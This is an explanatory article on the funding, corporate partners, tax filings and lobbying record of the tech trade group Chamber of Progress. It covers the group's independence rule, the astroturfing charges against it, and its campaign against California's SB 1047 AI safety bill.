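# The corporate partners of Chamber of Progress and the disputes over its funding

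## What Chamber of Progress is and what its partner list discloses

Chamber of Progress is an American trade association for technology companies, based in McLean, Virginia. It describes itself as center-left and directs most of its effort at Democratic politicians. It takes positions on antitrust, self-driving cars, online speech and artificial intelligence, and in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Critics call the group a front for the companies that fund it. It publishes the names of these companies, which it calls corporate partners, but its policy is not to disclose how much they pay.

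Adam Kovacevich, the founder and chief executive of Chamber of Progress, incorporated the group in Virginia in November 2020 and announced it on March 29, 2021. According to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition*, Kovacevich had led Google's policy and external affairs team, headed government relations at the scooter company Lime and worked for Democrats on Capitol Hill. He told Axios that the tech industry's "political honeymoon" had lasted almost to the end of the Obama years and that "the next step is marriage counseling." The launch agenda combined the industry's usual concerns, such as competition policy and Section 230 (the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post), with income inequality, the social safety net and climate change.

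Chamber of Progress also says it wants to "shape the kind of Democrats who win in 2026", according to *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech* (Shaw, 2026). Helen Milby, a member of its advisory board, is also treasurer and top paid fundraising adviser of the political action committee that supports the New Democrat Coalition, a bloc of 114 moderate House Democrats.

Chamber of Progress is a 501(c)(6), the tax category for business leagues. Groups in this category pay no income tax on their main activity and may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. PlainCharity, a site that republishes the IRS's list of exempt organizations, dates the group's tax-exemption ruling to August 2021. Payments to a 501(c)(6) are not charitable gifts, but a company can usually deduct them as a business expense, except for the part that funds lobbying.

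### The partners, from 2021 to 2026

Axios named 13 companies at the launch: Amazon, Google, Facebook, DoorDash, Getaround, Instacart, Lime, Twitter, Uber, Waymo, Wing, Zillow and Automattic. Kovacevich said the companies were contributing money but would have no board seats and no vote on policy. Google, the robotaxi company Waymo and the drone delivery company Wing all belong to Alphabet, so the list represented fewer than 13 independent backers. Kovacevich had worked for both Google and Lime, which means four of the 13 were his former employers or their sister companies.

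Apple, Lyft, the self-driving company Nuro, the ticket resale site StubHub and the car-sharing company Turo joined after the launch, most of them probably by the end of 2021. The group's website still had a public partners page in July 2024. The most recent evidence is from October 21, 2026, when Shaw named Google, OpenAI and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among the group's corporate backers. This confirms Google's backing, which some secondary accounts of the funding leave out.

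| Main business | Partners at launch (March 2021) | Companies that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms and AI developers | Amazon, Google, Facebook (now Meta), Twitter | Apple, OpenAI |
| Rides, delivery and vehicle hire | DoorDash, Getaround, Instacart, Lime, Uber, Wing | Lyft, Turo |
| Self-driving vehicles | Waymo | Nuro |
| Housing, web publishing, tickets, cryptocurrency | Zillow, Automattic | StubHub, Coinbase |

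The table lists companies that have been partners at some point, not the partners as of December 2026. Departures are harder to establish than arrivals. Amazon, Meta, DoorDash, Instacart, Uber, Waymo, Wing and Zillow all appear in accounts written after the launch. Twitter, Getaround, Lime and Automattic do not. They may have left, or the later accounts may have named only some of the partners.

Shaw's article mentions the chip maker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the AI developer Anthropic, but in connection with GlobalWIN, a separate nonprofit that Milby runs. Anthropic and a16z are GlobalWIN partners, and Nvidia's chief marketing officer joined a dinner on one of its trips for congressional staff. These links are not evidence either way about whether the three companies pay Chamber of Progress.

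OpenAI and Turo have both been partners, but even a complete and current list would not show how much each paid, what share of the budget that covered, or whether the money was for general support or a particular campaign. The group employs a director of company partnerships and development, Brett Fleming, who previously worked to expand corporate support at the R Street Institute, a think tank.

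### What the tax returns add

Nonprofits report their total income and spending each year in a public return, Form 990. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress* page, which draws on those returns. For 2020, when the group had only just formed, it reported $150,021 in income and no spending.

| Year | Total income | Program service income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
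|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.6 million | $9.8 million | $6.2 million | $4.6 million |
| 2022 | $29.9 million | $29.7 million | $24.2 million | $10.3 million |
| 2023 | $8.7 million | $8.7 million | $6.5 million | $12.4 million |
| 2024 | $9.7 million | $9.5 million | $8.2 million | $14.0 million |

In its 2022 return, reproduced by Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings, the group labeled all $29.7 million of its program service income "partnership dues." If the same label fits the other years, as seems likely, partners supplied about 98% of the nearly $59 million that the group took in from 2021 through 2024. There is no sign of a broad base of small donors. By the end of 2024, the group had saved enough to cover about 20 months of spending at that year's rate, so losing one ordinary partner would not have threatened it in the short run.

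The odd year is 2022. Dues tripled, then fell by $21 million the year after. A flat annual subscription would not behave like that unless the number of partners had swung just as wildly, and it seems much more likely that one or several companies paid large extra sums. The spending side fits this reading. Siviq's data include $20.4 million in "project expenses", close to the $20 million by which dues had risen. The five highest-paid contractors received $20.2 million between them, about 84% of all spending:

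- Penta Group, for public affairs consulting: $10.9 million
- Beekeeper Group, for communications, advocacy and digital work: $6.8 million
- Path to Victory, for strategic communication: $1.8 million
- Normington Petts, for polling and research: $0.7 million
- Black Rock Group, for advertising and marketing advice: $0.2 million

Pay and benefits for the group's own staff came to $1.9 million.

The subject of the campaign has to be inferred. Congress was then considering antitrust bills against the largest technology platforms, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Chamber of Progress* page lists two of them among the bills the group lobbied on: Senator Amy Klobuchar's Competition and Antitrust Law Enforcement Reform Act and the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Representative David Cicilline sponsored in the House. The broadcasting regulator's public archive, the FCC's *Political Files*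 (2022), also holds a contract and invoices for television advertising between May 30 and July 1, 2022, under the name "Chamber for Progress." The return has no figure for any single company, so it can't be used to test the obvious guess that the companies with most to lose from the antitrust bills paid for most of the campaign.

Because companies cannot deduct lobbying costs, a trade association normally has to tell its members how much of their dues went to lobbying and political work. On its 2022 return, Chamber of Progress put that amount at $24,240,229, which was its entire spending for the year, and its notices to partners treated all of their dues as nondeductible. The figure may overstate how much the group lobbied, because an association that understates the lobbying share can owe tax on the difference, which makes declaring everything the safe choice. The tax definition is also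 broad and includes appeals to the public. The group paid outside lobbyists only $255,000.

The smaller items in that return include a $10,000 payment to the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to state legislatures. The group also described three programs: advocacy on technology regulation, advocacy for broadband access and progressive social and tax policy, and legal work on content moderation. It gave no dollar amount for any of them, so readers cannot tell how much of the money went to the progressive causes in its mission statement and how much went to work on the regulation of its partners' products.

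### Why the tax returns name no companies

Tax-exempt organizations normally report contributors of $5,000 or more in a year on Schedule B, an attachment to Form 990. Until 2020, a 501(c)(6) had to give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) these contributors' names and addresses, although the public copy left the names out. Treasury regulations of May 2020 ended that requirement for most tax-exempt organizations other than charities and political organizations. A 501(c)(6) now reports the amounts without the names, which it keeps in its own records in case the IRS asks for them.

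Chamber of Progress's 2022 return does not show even the amounts, because the group marked Schedule B as not required. Schedule B covers contributions, and the group booked its partners' money as dues. From 2020 through 2024, it reported contributions only in 2021, when they totaled $825,000. Its public list of partners therefore discloses more than tax law requires. Many 501(c)(6) organizations name nobody, and critics who compare Chamber of Progress with a secretly funded group have a weak case on this point. The group has chosen not to publish what each partner pays, and the law does not require it to.

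### What the lobbying records add

According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, federal lobbying law requires a lobbyist who registers to identify any affiliated organization that contributes more than $5,000 toward the lobbying in a quarter and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling it. A partner that pays a large sum but takes no such part need not be named, so if the group's rule that partners have no vote or veto describes its practice accurately, most partners would have no reason to appear in the filings. The Lobbying Disclosure Act also exempts contributors that the client already names on its public website, unless they run the lobbying in whole or in major part. Chamber of Progress's partners page may therefore help meet this exemption as well as serve openness.

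The group is registered to lobby in its own name and has also hired outside firms. U.S. Senate records show Avoq registered for it from April 2022 and Corcoran Street Group from March 2024. Corcoran's final report, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), covers the last quarter of 2024 and gives December 31 as the termination date. One of its two lobbyists, Brad Howard, had been communications director of the Blue Dog Coalition, a caucus of centrist House Democrats, and chief of staff to Representative Stephanie Murphy.

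Corcoran's report is more useful for the subjects it lists than for what it shows about money. The firm lobbied the House of Representatives under ten issue headings. Several closely match the business of known partners, including autonomous vehicles (Waymo and Nuro) and a bill to set rules for digital assets, which the group supported (Coinbase). Other subjects lack such a match. For example, the firm briefed House offices on a "Cost of Living Agenda" covering housing, energy and health care, and supported a bill to fund local efforts to build more homes. On AI, it backed the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers and students access to shared computing resources and data, and the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict unauthorized computer-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness. The NO FAKES Act would limit what AI companies' products may do, so the group has not opposed every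 federal rule on AI.

The group's record in California is more adversarial, at least in the most visible part. CalMatters' *Chamber Of Progress* page, part of the news organization's database of the state legislature, lists 46 entries for testimony and 43 positions on bills, with hearings as recent as July 1, 2026. The database covers 2015 to 2018 and then 2023 onward, so it misses the group's first two years. Of the ten positions at the top of the list, eight are against the bill and two are in favor, though ten is too few to give a reliable rate of opposition. The bills it opposed included AB 1018 and SB 947, on automated decision systems, SB 951, on notice to workers displaced by technology, and AB 2564, on surveillance pricing. The two it supported were SB 1159, on AI transparency and governance, and a bill on construction defects.

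CalMatters' entries record what the group's representatives told legislators but not what the group spent to send them. Employers of lobbyists report their payments to lobbyists in quarterly filings with California's Secretary of State, but those filings don't show how much of the money came from each partner.

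## The rule that partners have no vote or veto, and how it has been challenged

When critics raise its funding, Chamber of Progress answers that its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions." This rule appears at the foot of its press releases, such as *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The group adds that it does not speak for individual partner companies and keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree."

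The group used the same wording in Europe in February 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in the EU, had alleged that technology companies and their associations were trying to weaken or stop the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which targets addictive features of social media. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the organizations to respond. In Chamber of Progress (2026), Kay Jebelli, the group's senior director for Europe, restated the rule and then argued that existing EU laws already address the same issues.

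Kovacevich explained the rule in *Adam Kovacevich*, a January 2022 interview in Brunswick Review. He said that company representatives ran several of the trade associations he had belonged to, which had "devolved into companies vetoing each other back and forth." He also saw a gap on the center left, because public interest groups funded by both companies and foundations faced pressure to take only foundation money and oppose the industry. So Chamber of Progress has no board of member companies. Kovacevich tells prospective partners that he wants them to be "70% thrilled" to have "an effective bulldog" and to tolerate the other 30%, which he thinks is better than being "20% ho-hum happy" with a bland association. He said that only some companies accept this.

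The press releases present the rule as a sign of independence, but Kovacevich's argument to companies is mainly about effectiveness. He offers them an association that will fight hard for them because no other member can hold it back. Both descriptions can be accurate. A company that wants to defeat a bill benefits if more cautious partners can't block the campaign, provided the group already shares its view of the bill.

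Kovacevich called the arrangement similar to that of the US Chamber of Commerce, the large general business lobby, but the comparison is loose. The US Chamber has dozens of company executives on its board, including Erin Egan of Meta, Fred Humphries of Microsoft and Michelle Browdy of IBM. Its list marks one director as nonvoting, which implies that the others vote. No single company could easily control a board of that size, which may be what Kovacevich had in mind. But by his account companies have no board seats at Chamber of Progress, so on paper his rule is stricter. It is also stricter than the practice at TechNet, another technology trade association, where Kent Walker of Google and David Zapolsky of Amazon sit on the executive council.

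### What the rule leaves open

The rule excludes only formal control by partners. Companies can also influence a trade association by threatening to stop paying, and the association's choice of which companies to recruit can give them influence too. The evidence that partners have no formal control is the group's own statement, although critics do not base their case on any known instance of a partner voting on a position or blocking one.

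Partners without a vote can still threaten to stop paying. Kovacevich served on the board of the Internet Association, once the industry's main lobby group in Washington, which collapsed after members withdrew. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported that Microsoft and Uber were leaving, and attributed the association's declining influence partly to its silence on antitrust. Microsoft told Gizmodo that it reviews its memberships to "ensure alignment with our policy agenda." Google, Amazon and Meta had reportedly planned to cut their payments too. The association decided to close at the end of 2021 because it could not fill the funding gap, according to a news article reposted in Botgadget's *Big Tech split leads to demise of Internet Association* (2021).

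Chamber of Progress looks less fragile because it has large savings, and its income from partners rose in 2024 even though Meta left that year. The risk would be greater if one or two companies supplied most of the money, and the surge in dues in 2022 suggests this may sometimes happen. Such a company might not have to threaten anything, since the staff would know which positions could drive it away. Outsiders can't judge how strong this pressure is without knowing how much each company pays.

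Recruitment probably matters more. Kovacevich said the group welcomes companies that have "a policy or political target on their back or a market access challenge." Those with a market access challenge include companies that need approval city by city or state by state before they can offer a new service. He said he respected companies with neither problem, but had often seen them urge a trade association "not to stick its neck out." A company that joins on these terms probably agrees with the group about its most pressing political problem before it pays anything, so it has little need for a vote. The staff could believe everything they say in testimony and still side with the partners nearly every time.

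With cryptocurrency, for example, it is hard to establish whether the group's interest in the issue or in funding came first. Kovacevich said in the interview that the group was "starting to dabble in crypto," and by 2026 Coinbase was among its corporate backers. The group may have picked the issue and then found a company willing to support the work, or it may have picked the issue to attract such companies. Either would be compatible with the rule that partners have no vote or veto.

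### The Google email and the overlap with partners' interests

The most direct evidence of the group's closeness to a funder is a leaked email that Politico reported on in April 2021, about a month after the launch. In it, a member of Google's public affairs staff asked colleagues to help find candidates for a job at Chamber of Progress and mentioned that Google was in "regular communication" with the group. Politico described the relationship as "fairly cozy."

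The email is evidence that Google's help went beyond money and that the company took some interest in who worked at the group. It is weak evidence of control, because it concerned a vacancy rather than the group's position on a bill, and circulating a vacancy is different from choosing who fills it. Regular contact between a trade association and a company that funds it is also normal, especially when the association's founder used to run that company's policy team.

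The broader evidence is how often the group's positions suit its partners:

- It opposed efforts in California to reclassify some ride-hailing and delivery drivers as employees, which would have raised costs for Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart.
- It opposed bills to restrict ticket resale, StubHub's business.
- When Amazon workers in Alabama voted against a union in April 2021, it called the result a "progressive story."
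- It criticized Tesla, which does not appear among its known partners, for marketing cars as "self-driving" when they were not fully autonomous. Waymo, a competitor in that field, was a partner.

In the Brunswick Review interview, Kovacevich also argued against a proposed antitrust rule that would have stopped large platforms from favoring their own products. He said it would harm Google Maps in search results and Amazon Prime.

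This record makes it hard to see the group as a neutral judge of technology policy, which it does not claim to be. It doesn't show whether the group takes orders from its partners or recruits companies it already agrees with, because either would produce much the same record. Cases in which the group's position went against a partner's interests are more informative.

### Corporate taxes and age checks

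One such case came in April 2021, when Chamber of Progress supported a higher corporate tax to help pay for President Biden's infrastructure proposal, the American Jobs Plan. Amazon, Facebook and Google were all funding the group, and a higher rate would ordinarily raise any profitable partner's tax bill. That counts in favor of the group's independence, but it isn't clear how much effort it put into the issue. Mother Jones' *An Ex-Google Lobbyist Who Backed Jim Jordan Is Leading Big Tech’s Bid* reported that Kovacevich planned to pursue the group's progressive goals through means such as events and op-eds. Those plans look modest beside the group's heavy spending on outside firms in 2022, while Congress was considering the antitrust bills. Mother Jones described the apparent strategy as backing parts of the Democratic agenda to fend off technology regulation. Mike Lux of American Family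 Voices, a progressive advocacy group, saw no evidence that technology companies would put "energy or money or muscle" into progressive causes.

The rule faced a harder test in 2025, when the group's past and present funders disagreed over laws that several states were considering to verify the ages of people who download apps. Meta wanted Apple's and Google's app stores to do the checking, while Apple and Google said individual apps were better placed to do it. *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal, put the potential fines in the billions of dollars. Utah, Texas and Louisiana had passed laws that year placing the duty on app stores, and legislators in 20 states had introduced similar proposals with Meta's backing.

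Chamber of Progress campaigned against the app-store bills. Its arguments are set out most fully in Chamber of Progress' *Oppose SB 180* (2025), a February letter to a South Dakota Senate committee from Kouri Marshall, one of its state policy directors:

- Checking every user's age would require app stores to collect more personal data, which hackers could steal.
- A leak from services for LGBTQ+ people could expose their users to bullying or blackmail.
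- Divorced parents could use the consent requirement against each other, and abusive parents could use it to control their children.
- App developers understand the risks of their own apps better than app stores do, and the legislature "should not relieve" them of their responsibility.

The first three arguments concern users, and the fourth supports Apple and Google in their dispute with Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that Marshall also opposed Utah's bill, saying it placed a heavy burden on app stores. The bill's sponsor, Senator Todd Weiler, replied that it was easier to target two app stores than 10,000 developers.

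According to Insurance Journal, Meta left Chamber of Progress in 2024, and the group then became more aggressive in opposing all age verification bills. Kovacevich said he understood why a company might try to redirect policymakers toward its rivals, but that most legislators did not want to step into "a squabble between big tech giants." On this account, the group was not defying a current partner in its 2025 campaign. The timing also casts some doubt on the claim that money makes no difference, since the group's opposition hardened after Meta, which was on the other side, had left. However, many more of these bills came up in 2025, which could also explain the change.

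Fortune's *Google and Apple will have to verify kids’ ages when downloading apps* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, described Chamber of Progress as "largely funded by Apple, Google and Meta's European arm." Meta had just welcomed the Utah law requiring these age checks, while Robert Singleton, a director at Chamber of Progress, predicted that the state would waste time and money defending it in court. If AFP was right, some of Meta's money was still reaching the group while it opposed a law that Meta had praised. Meta may have ended its American partnership and kept a European one, which would reconcile the two reports, but neither confirms this. AFP gave no figures to support "largely."

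The group's opposition to all age verification bills is modest evidence in its favor. If it had been working only for the app stores, it would have had little reason to fight bills that put the duty on social media apps, the approach Apple and Google preferred. But Google also owns YouTube, so it has its own reasons to dislike rules for apps.

Other associations have also resisted Meta. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Meta had tried and failed to stop the Computer & Communications Industry Association from working against bills Meta supported. NetChoice, another trade group, opposed every age verification law and had ten lawsuits under way. Meta remained a member of both. An association whose largest funders disagree has to disappoint one of them or stay silent, so the dispute over app stores is little evidence of whether Chamber of Progress would oppose its partners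 when they agree.

### The astroturfing charge

Critics began to question the group's independence on the day it launched, when The Washington Times (2021) reported that opponents of large technology companies on both the left and right saw it as another disguise for industry lobbying. Sarah Miller, executive director of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, called it an "astroturf group," meaning that it posed as progressive to head off regulation of its members. Jane Chung of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "just a front group for advancing corporate interests in Washington."

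The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, has been the most persistent of these critics. In *The Harris Campaign Doesn't Need Adam Kovacevich's Advice*, Boyle (2024) called Kovacevich "Big Tech-funded" in a dispute over whether a Harris administration should appoint people with corporate backgrounds. The following month, the project's *Silicon Valley's Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* (2024) described Chamber of Progress's aim as "turning Silicon Valley's policy preferences into the Democratic platform" behind a "progressive facade." Kovacevich blamed the project for President Biden's unpopularity, saying it had "torpedoed Biden nominees with business experience."

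Senator Klobuchar, who sponsored one of the antitrust bills the group lobbied on, made the narrower complaint that the group was really "the tech companies' Chamber of Commerce," and that the Chamber of Commerce at least had "a real name." This is easier to defend than the charge of astroturfing, which usually means disguising paid advocacy as the work of independent citizens or causes. Chamber of Progress calls itself a technology industry coalition and names its partners on its website. Its disclosures to legislators can be less complete. The South Dakota letter introduced the group as "a tech industry association" but did not mention that Apple and Google, the owners of the two largest app stores, helped fund it.

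The group also has Democratic supporters. Representative Ami Bera of California, a member of the New Democrat Coalition, endorsed it at the launch and said Democrats would work with it "in defining the next chapter of tech policy." Kovacevich answers the charge of false progressivism by saying that the critics are a minority in their own party. He told Brunswick Review that, according to the group's polling, at most 25% to 30% of Democrats wanted to break up the largest companies, and that what he called "latte liberals" were overrepresented in journalism and on political staffs. Even if the polling is right, it measures whether Democrats share the group's views, not whether its funders shape those views.

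Reporters do use the partner list. In 2023, the California Assembly passed the California Journalism Preservation Act, a bill to make companies such as Google and Meta pay publishers for news links. Chamber of Progress argued that the money would disproportionately enrich "disinformation giants like Fox News and the New York Post," a point likely to appeal to Democrats. In *Big Tech-Backed Group Tries to Kill California Bill*, the Michigan Star reported that the group listed Google and Meta as partners and that Kovacevich had once led Google's US policy strategy. Readers could then weigh the argument knowing that both companies funded the group, but not how much each had paid.

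Google was much less open in its 2025 campaign against another California bill, AB 566. The law, which Governor Newsom signed that October, requires browsers from 2027 to let users automatically tell websites not to share their personal data. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* reported that Google took no public position but emailed small business owners, asking them to sign a petition against the bill. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that lists Google and Amazon as funders and partners. The bill's author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, learned of the emails only when a reporter asked about them. Google also reported paying almost $100,000 for lobbying that year to the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the public opposition. None of this is evidence about Chamber of Progress, but it suggests that publishing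 funders' names, as both groups do, is not by itself a defense against the charge of astroturfing.

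## The AI safety bills and the argument from funding

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Chamber of Progress opposed it from March until Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. By then, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that no known model had yet used that much computing power.

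Developers of these models would have had to test whether the models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out severe cyberattacks. They would also have needed a safety plan and a way to shut down models under their control. The state attorney general could have sued the developer of a model that caused a catastrophe. Employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection.

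Chamber of Progress first fought a broader version of the bill, which had no cost threshold. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood on March 20, says its central requirement was that developers decide, before training a model, whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. If a developer could, it had to certify this to a new state office under penalty of perjury. If not, it could still train the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

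### The group's case against the bill

Todd O'Boyle, the group's senior director for technology policy, criticized the bill in a March 11 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Chamber of Progress, 2024). He argued that the harms were speculative, "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality," and objected that the bill regulated developers rather than the people who misused their models. He also said it would "entrench the largest incumbent players" because it treated "derivative" models, built on existing ones, more leniently than new ones. He praised one part of the bill, a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

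The complaint about misuse had the firmest basis in the bill's text. The bill counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model, which would be hard to predict before training. But O'Boyle overstated the duty when he wrote that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm." The March 20 version listed mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million from certain causes, and comparably severe threats. It also excused good-faith errors that a developer reported promptly. Developers who could not rule out a hazard had an alternative route, so it is doubtful that the bill would have brought development "to a halt."

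O'Boyle's version of the entrenchment argument was even weaker. Lighter rules for derivative models would have helped the many startups that build on other companies' models. A startup that wanted to train its own frontier model would have faced the full rules, but so would Google or OpenAI each time it trained a new one. A better argument would have been that the March version also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, so as training became cheaper, the bill could have reached much smaller companies.

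Chamber of Progress repeated these points on a campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, and added that the bill might violate the First Amendment and that perjury carries up to four years in prison. It also quoted another opponent who called the bill "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps with closed models." The page's list of opponents included a16z and TechNet but not Google or Meta, which may not have declared their opposition when the group compiled the list.

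### The amendments, the coalition letter and the veto

Wiener changed the bill several times in response to critics, and some of the changes dealt directly with the group's objections.

| Objection | Later change to the bill |
|---|---|
| It would burden startups | Covered only models costing more than $100 million to train |
| Developers could go to prison over a safety certificate | Removed criminal penalties for perjury |
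| No developer could promise that a model was safe | Replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Shifted responsibility when someone else had substantially modified the model |
| The harms were speculative | No change |

At a public meeting covered in Transformer's *Wiener*, Wiener announced the cost threshold and promised to clarify that developers would not be liable for models that others had significantly modified. Daily Sabah reported the removal of the perjury penalties. *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, a post in Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, described the August changes, which also scrapped the proposed Frontier Model Division and stopped the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless a model had caused catastrophic harm or posed an imminent risk.

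On August 27, after these changes, Chamber of Progress and seven other organizations asked Newsom to veto the bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) reproduces their letter. The other signers were NetChoice, TechFreedom, Engine, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Context Fund, the Bay Area Council and the R Street Institute.

One passage, on California's "engineering talent" and "world-class universities", matches O'Boyle's March letter almost word for word, so Chamber of Progress probably helped draft it. The signers accepted that supporters had made the amendments "in good faith" but said the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They again called the harms theoretical, since nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also objected that the new threshold depended on average market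 prices for cloud computing, which are hard to establish because large customers negotiate their own rates.

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that Chamber of Progress also released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down". Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected mainly that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. This was close to the group's view that the law should target how models are used. But Newsom also worried that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and he rejected the idea that the state should wait for proof of harm. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as saying "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur."

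It is hard to know how much the group's campaign contributed. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reports that more than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

### Would the bill have helped the largest companies?

Several of the largest AI developers opposed SB 1047, though some might have been expected to support it if it would have shielded them from competition. Google and Meta, both partners of Chamber of Progress for at least part of 2024, wrote to legislators against it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions for AI development" and Meta's that the bill would "deter AI innovation." OpenAI, which has also been a partner, came out against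 it in August. The supporter's account on Astral Codex Ten also listed all three companies as opponents. Among the leading developers, Anthropic, which is not a known partner, came closest to endorsing the bill, saying that the amended version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs."

The companies' opposition counts against the entrenchment argument but does not refute it. Google might reasonably oppose new costs and legal risks even if it could bear them more easily than a startup. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organization that sponsored the bill, told The Markup that liability was what the companies feared. Obsolete similarly argued that a licensing system might favor established companies, but that no company wants more liability.

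Meta had a further reason, because it released its Llama models for anyone to download and modify. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, complained that the bill would make developers partly responsible for what others built with downloaded models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. If that risk had led Meta to stop releasing Llama models, startups relying on free models would have had to pay for closed ones. The bill could then have helped companies such as OpenAI and Google but hurt Meta, which is itself one of the largest companies.

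This is the best version of the entrenchment argument, and it doesn't depend on startups training $100 million models. Its weak point is the prediction that companies would stop releasing models, which was harder to defend after Wiener limited responsibility for modified ones. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, raised a separate concern that the bill could also cover models trained by public bodies, charities or groups of researchers.

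A group funded by large companies would normally gain credibility by opposing a bill on the grounds that it helps large companies, since the group would seem to be arguing against its funders' interests. But Chamber of Progress's partners sought the same result in their own letters, so the argument deserves no extra weight as a sign of the group's independence.

### Who raised the group's funding

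Reporters tied Chamber of Progress to its funders in the debate over SB 1047. Reporting on the veto of September 29, 2024, The Verge called the group "a coalition that represents Amazon, Meta, and Google." Engadget referred to "the trade group repping tech giants such as Amazon, Apple and Google" but did not name it, so it may have meant a different association. MPR News (2024), carrying a national NPR report on September 30, mentioned "trade groups representing Google and Meta", also without naming them. Pluribus News noted that Kovacevich had worked at Google but did not mention the group's current partners.

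The Verge's wording is slightly inaccurate because Chamber of Progress says it does not speak for individual partners, and Meta left the group sometime in 2024, possibly before the veto. But the wording gave readers a useful fact about the group, since they could not tell from its name that it had any connection to Amazon or Google.

The bill's author and sponsors spoke about the industry in general:

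- **Around the end of May 2024:** Wiener said that big technology companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly." Transformer reported that he pointed to TechNet's opposition.
- **August 12:** Gandhi told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech."
- **August 15:** Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, another sponsor, told Lovely that the industry was "allergic to regulation."
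- **August 28:** Olle told The American Prospect that it was "no surprise the public doesn’t trust Big Tech to regulate themselves."
- **After the veto on September 29:** In Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called for "oversight of massive corporations" and Olle blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry."

No legislator appears to be on record citing Chamber of Progress's partner list against its arguments on SB 1047. The closest parallel is Lovely's argument about TechNet and a16z. He named OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta as TechNet members, and pointed out that a16z, which claimed to defend "little tech", had invested in OpenAI and Facebook.

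One likely reason is that critics had little need for the list. In the 2023 dispute over payments for news, The Michigan Star used it to connect the group's arguments with Google and Meta. In the debate over SB 1047, both companies had themselves signed letters against the bill, so critics could quote them directly to show that large technology companies opposed it.

Neither Kovacevich nor O'Boyle seems to have answered the funding charge directly in this debate. The closest reply is the standing notice under the group's press releases, including the one on the coalition letter, that partners have no vote or veto. Kovacevich's public comments were about politics and the economy. He told Pluribus News he expected the veto because Newsom saw the technology industry as "a crown jewel of California’s economy."

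### How much the funding argument proves

Knowing who funds a group helps most when readers have to rely on its judgment. Anyone could read SB 1047 to check whether it threatened developers with perjury charges, regardless of who paid O'Boyle's salary. But the claim that companies would leave California was a forecast, and a group that depends on those companies has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Wiener had a better answer to that forecast than an objection to the group's funding. He recalled that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had also said everyone would leave, and "that did not happen."

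A group's funding also helps show whom it can claim to represent. O'Boyle's letter presented startups as the main victims of the bill. Chamber of Progress had some younger companies among its partners, but its known partners in frontier AI were among the largest companies in the field, so the letter was poor evidence of what AI startups wanted. A letter from more than 130 startup founders and the incubator Y Combinator was better evidence, though Y Combinator had invested in OpenAI.

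Opponents of the bill used a similar argument against its supporters. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, received money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with ties to effective altruism. Many people in that movement give priority to the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Goldman reported in July 2024 that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, responded to a list of supporters linked to the movement by writing, "EA just doing EA things." The list included organizations funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

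Tan's remark has the same limits as the charge against Chamber of Progress. Open Philanthropy's money is a reason to ask whether the center spoke for the wider public, and to check its estimates of catastrophic risk against those of people outside the movement. It has no bearing on whether a $100 million threshold was too low. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued in a similar way when he said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content." That may have been true of some, but it did not answer their objections.

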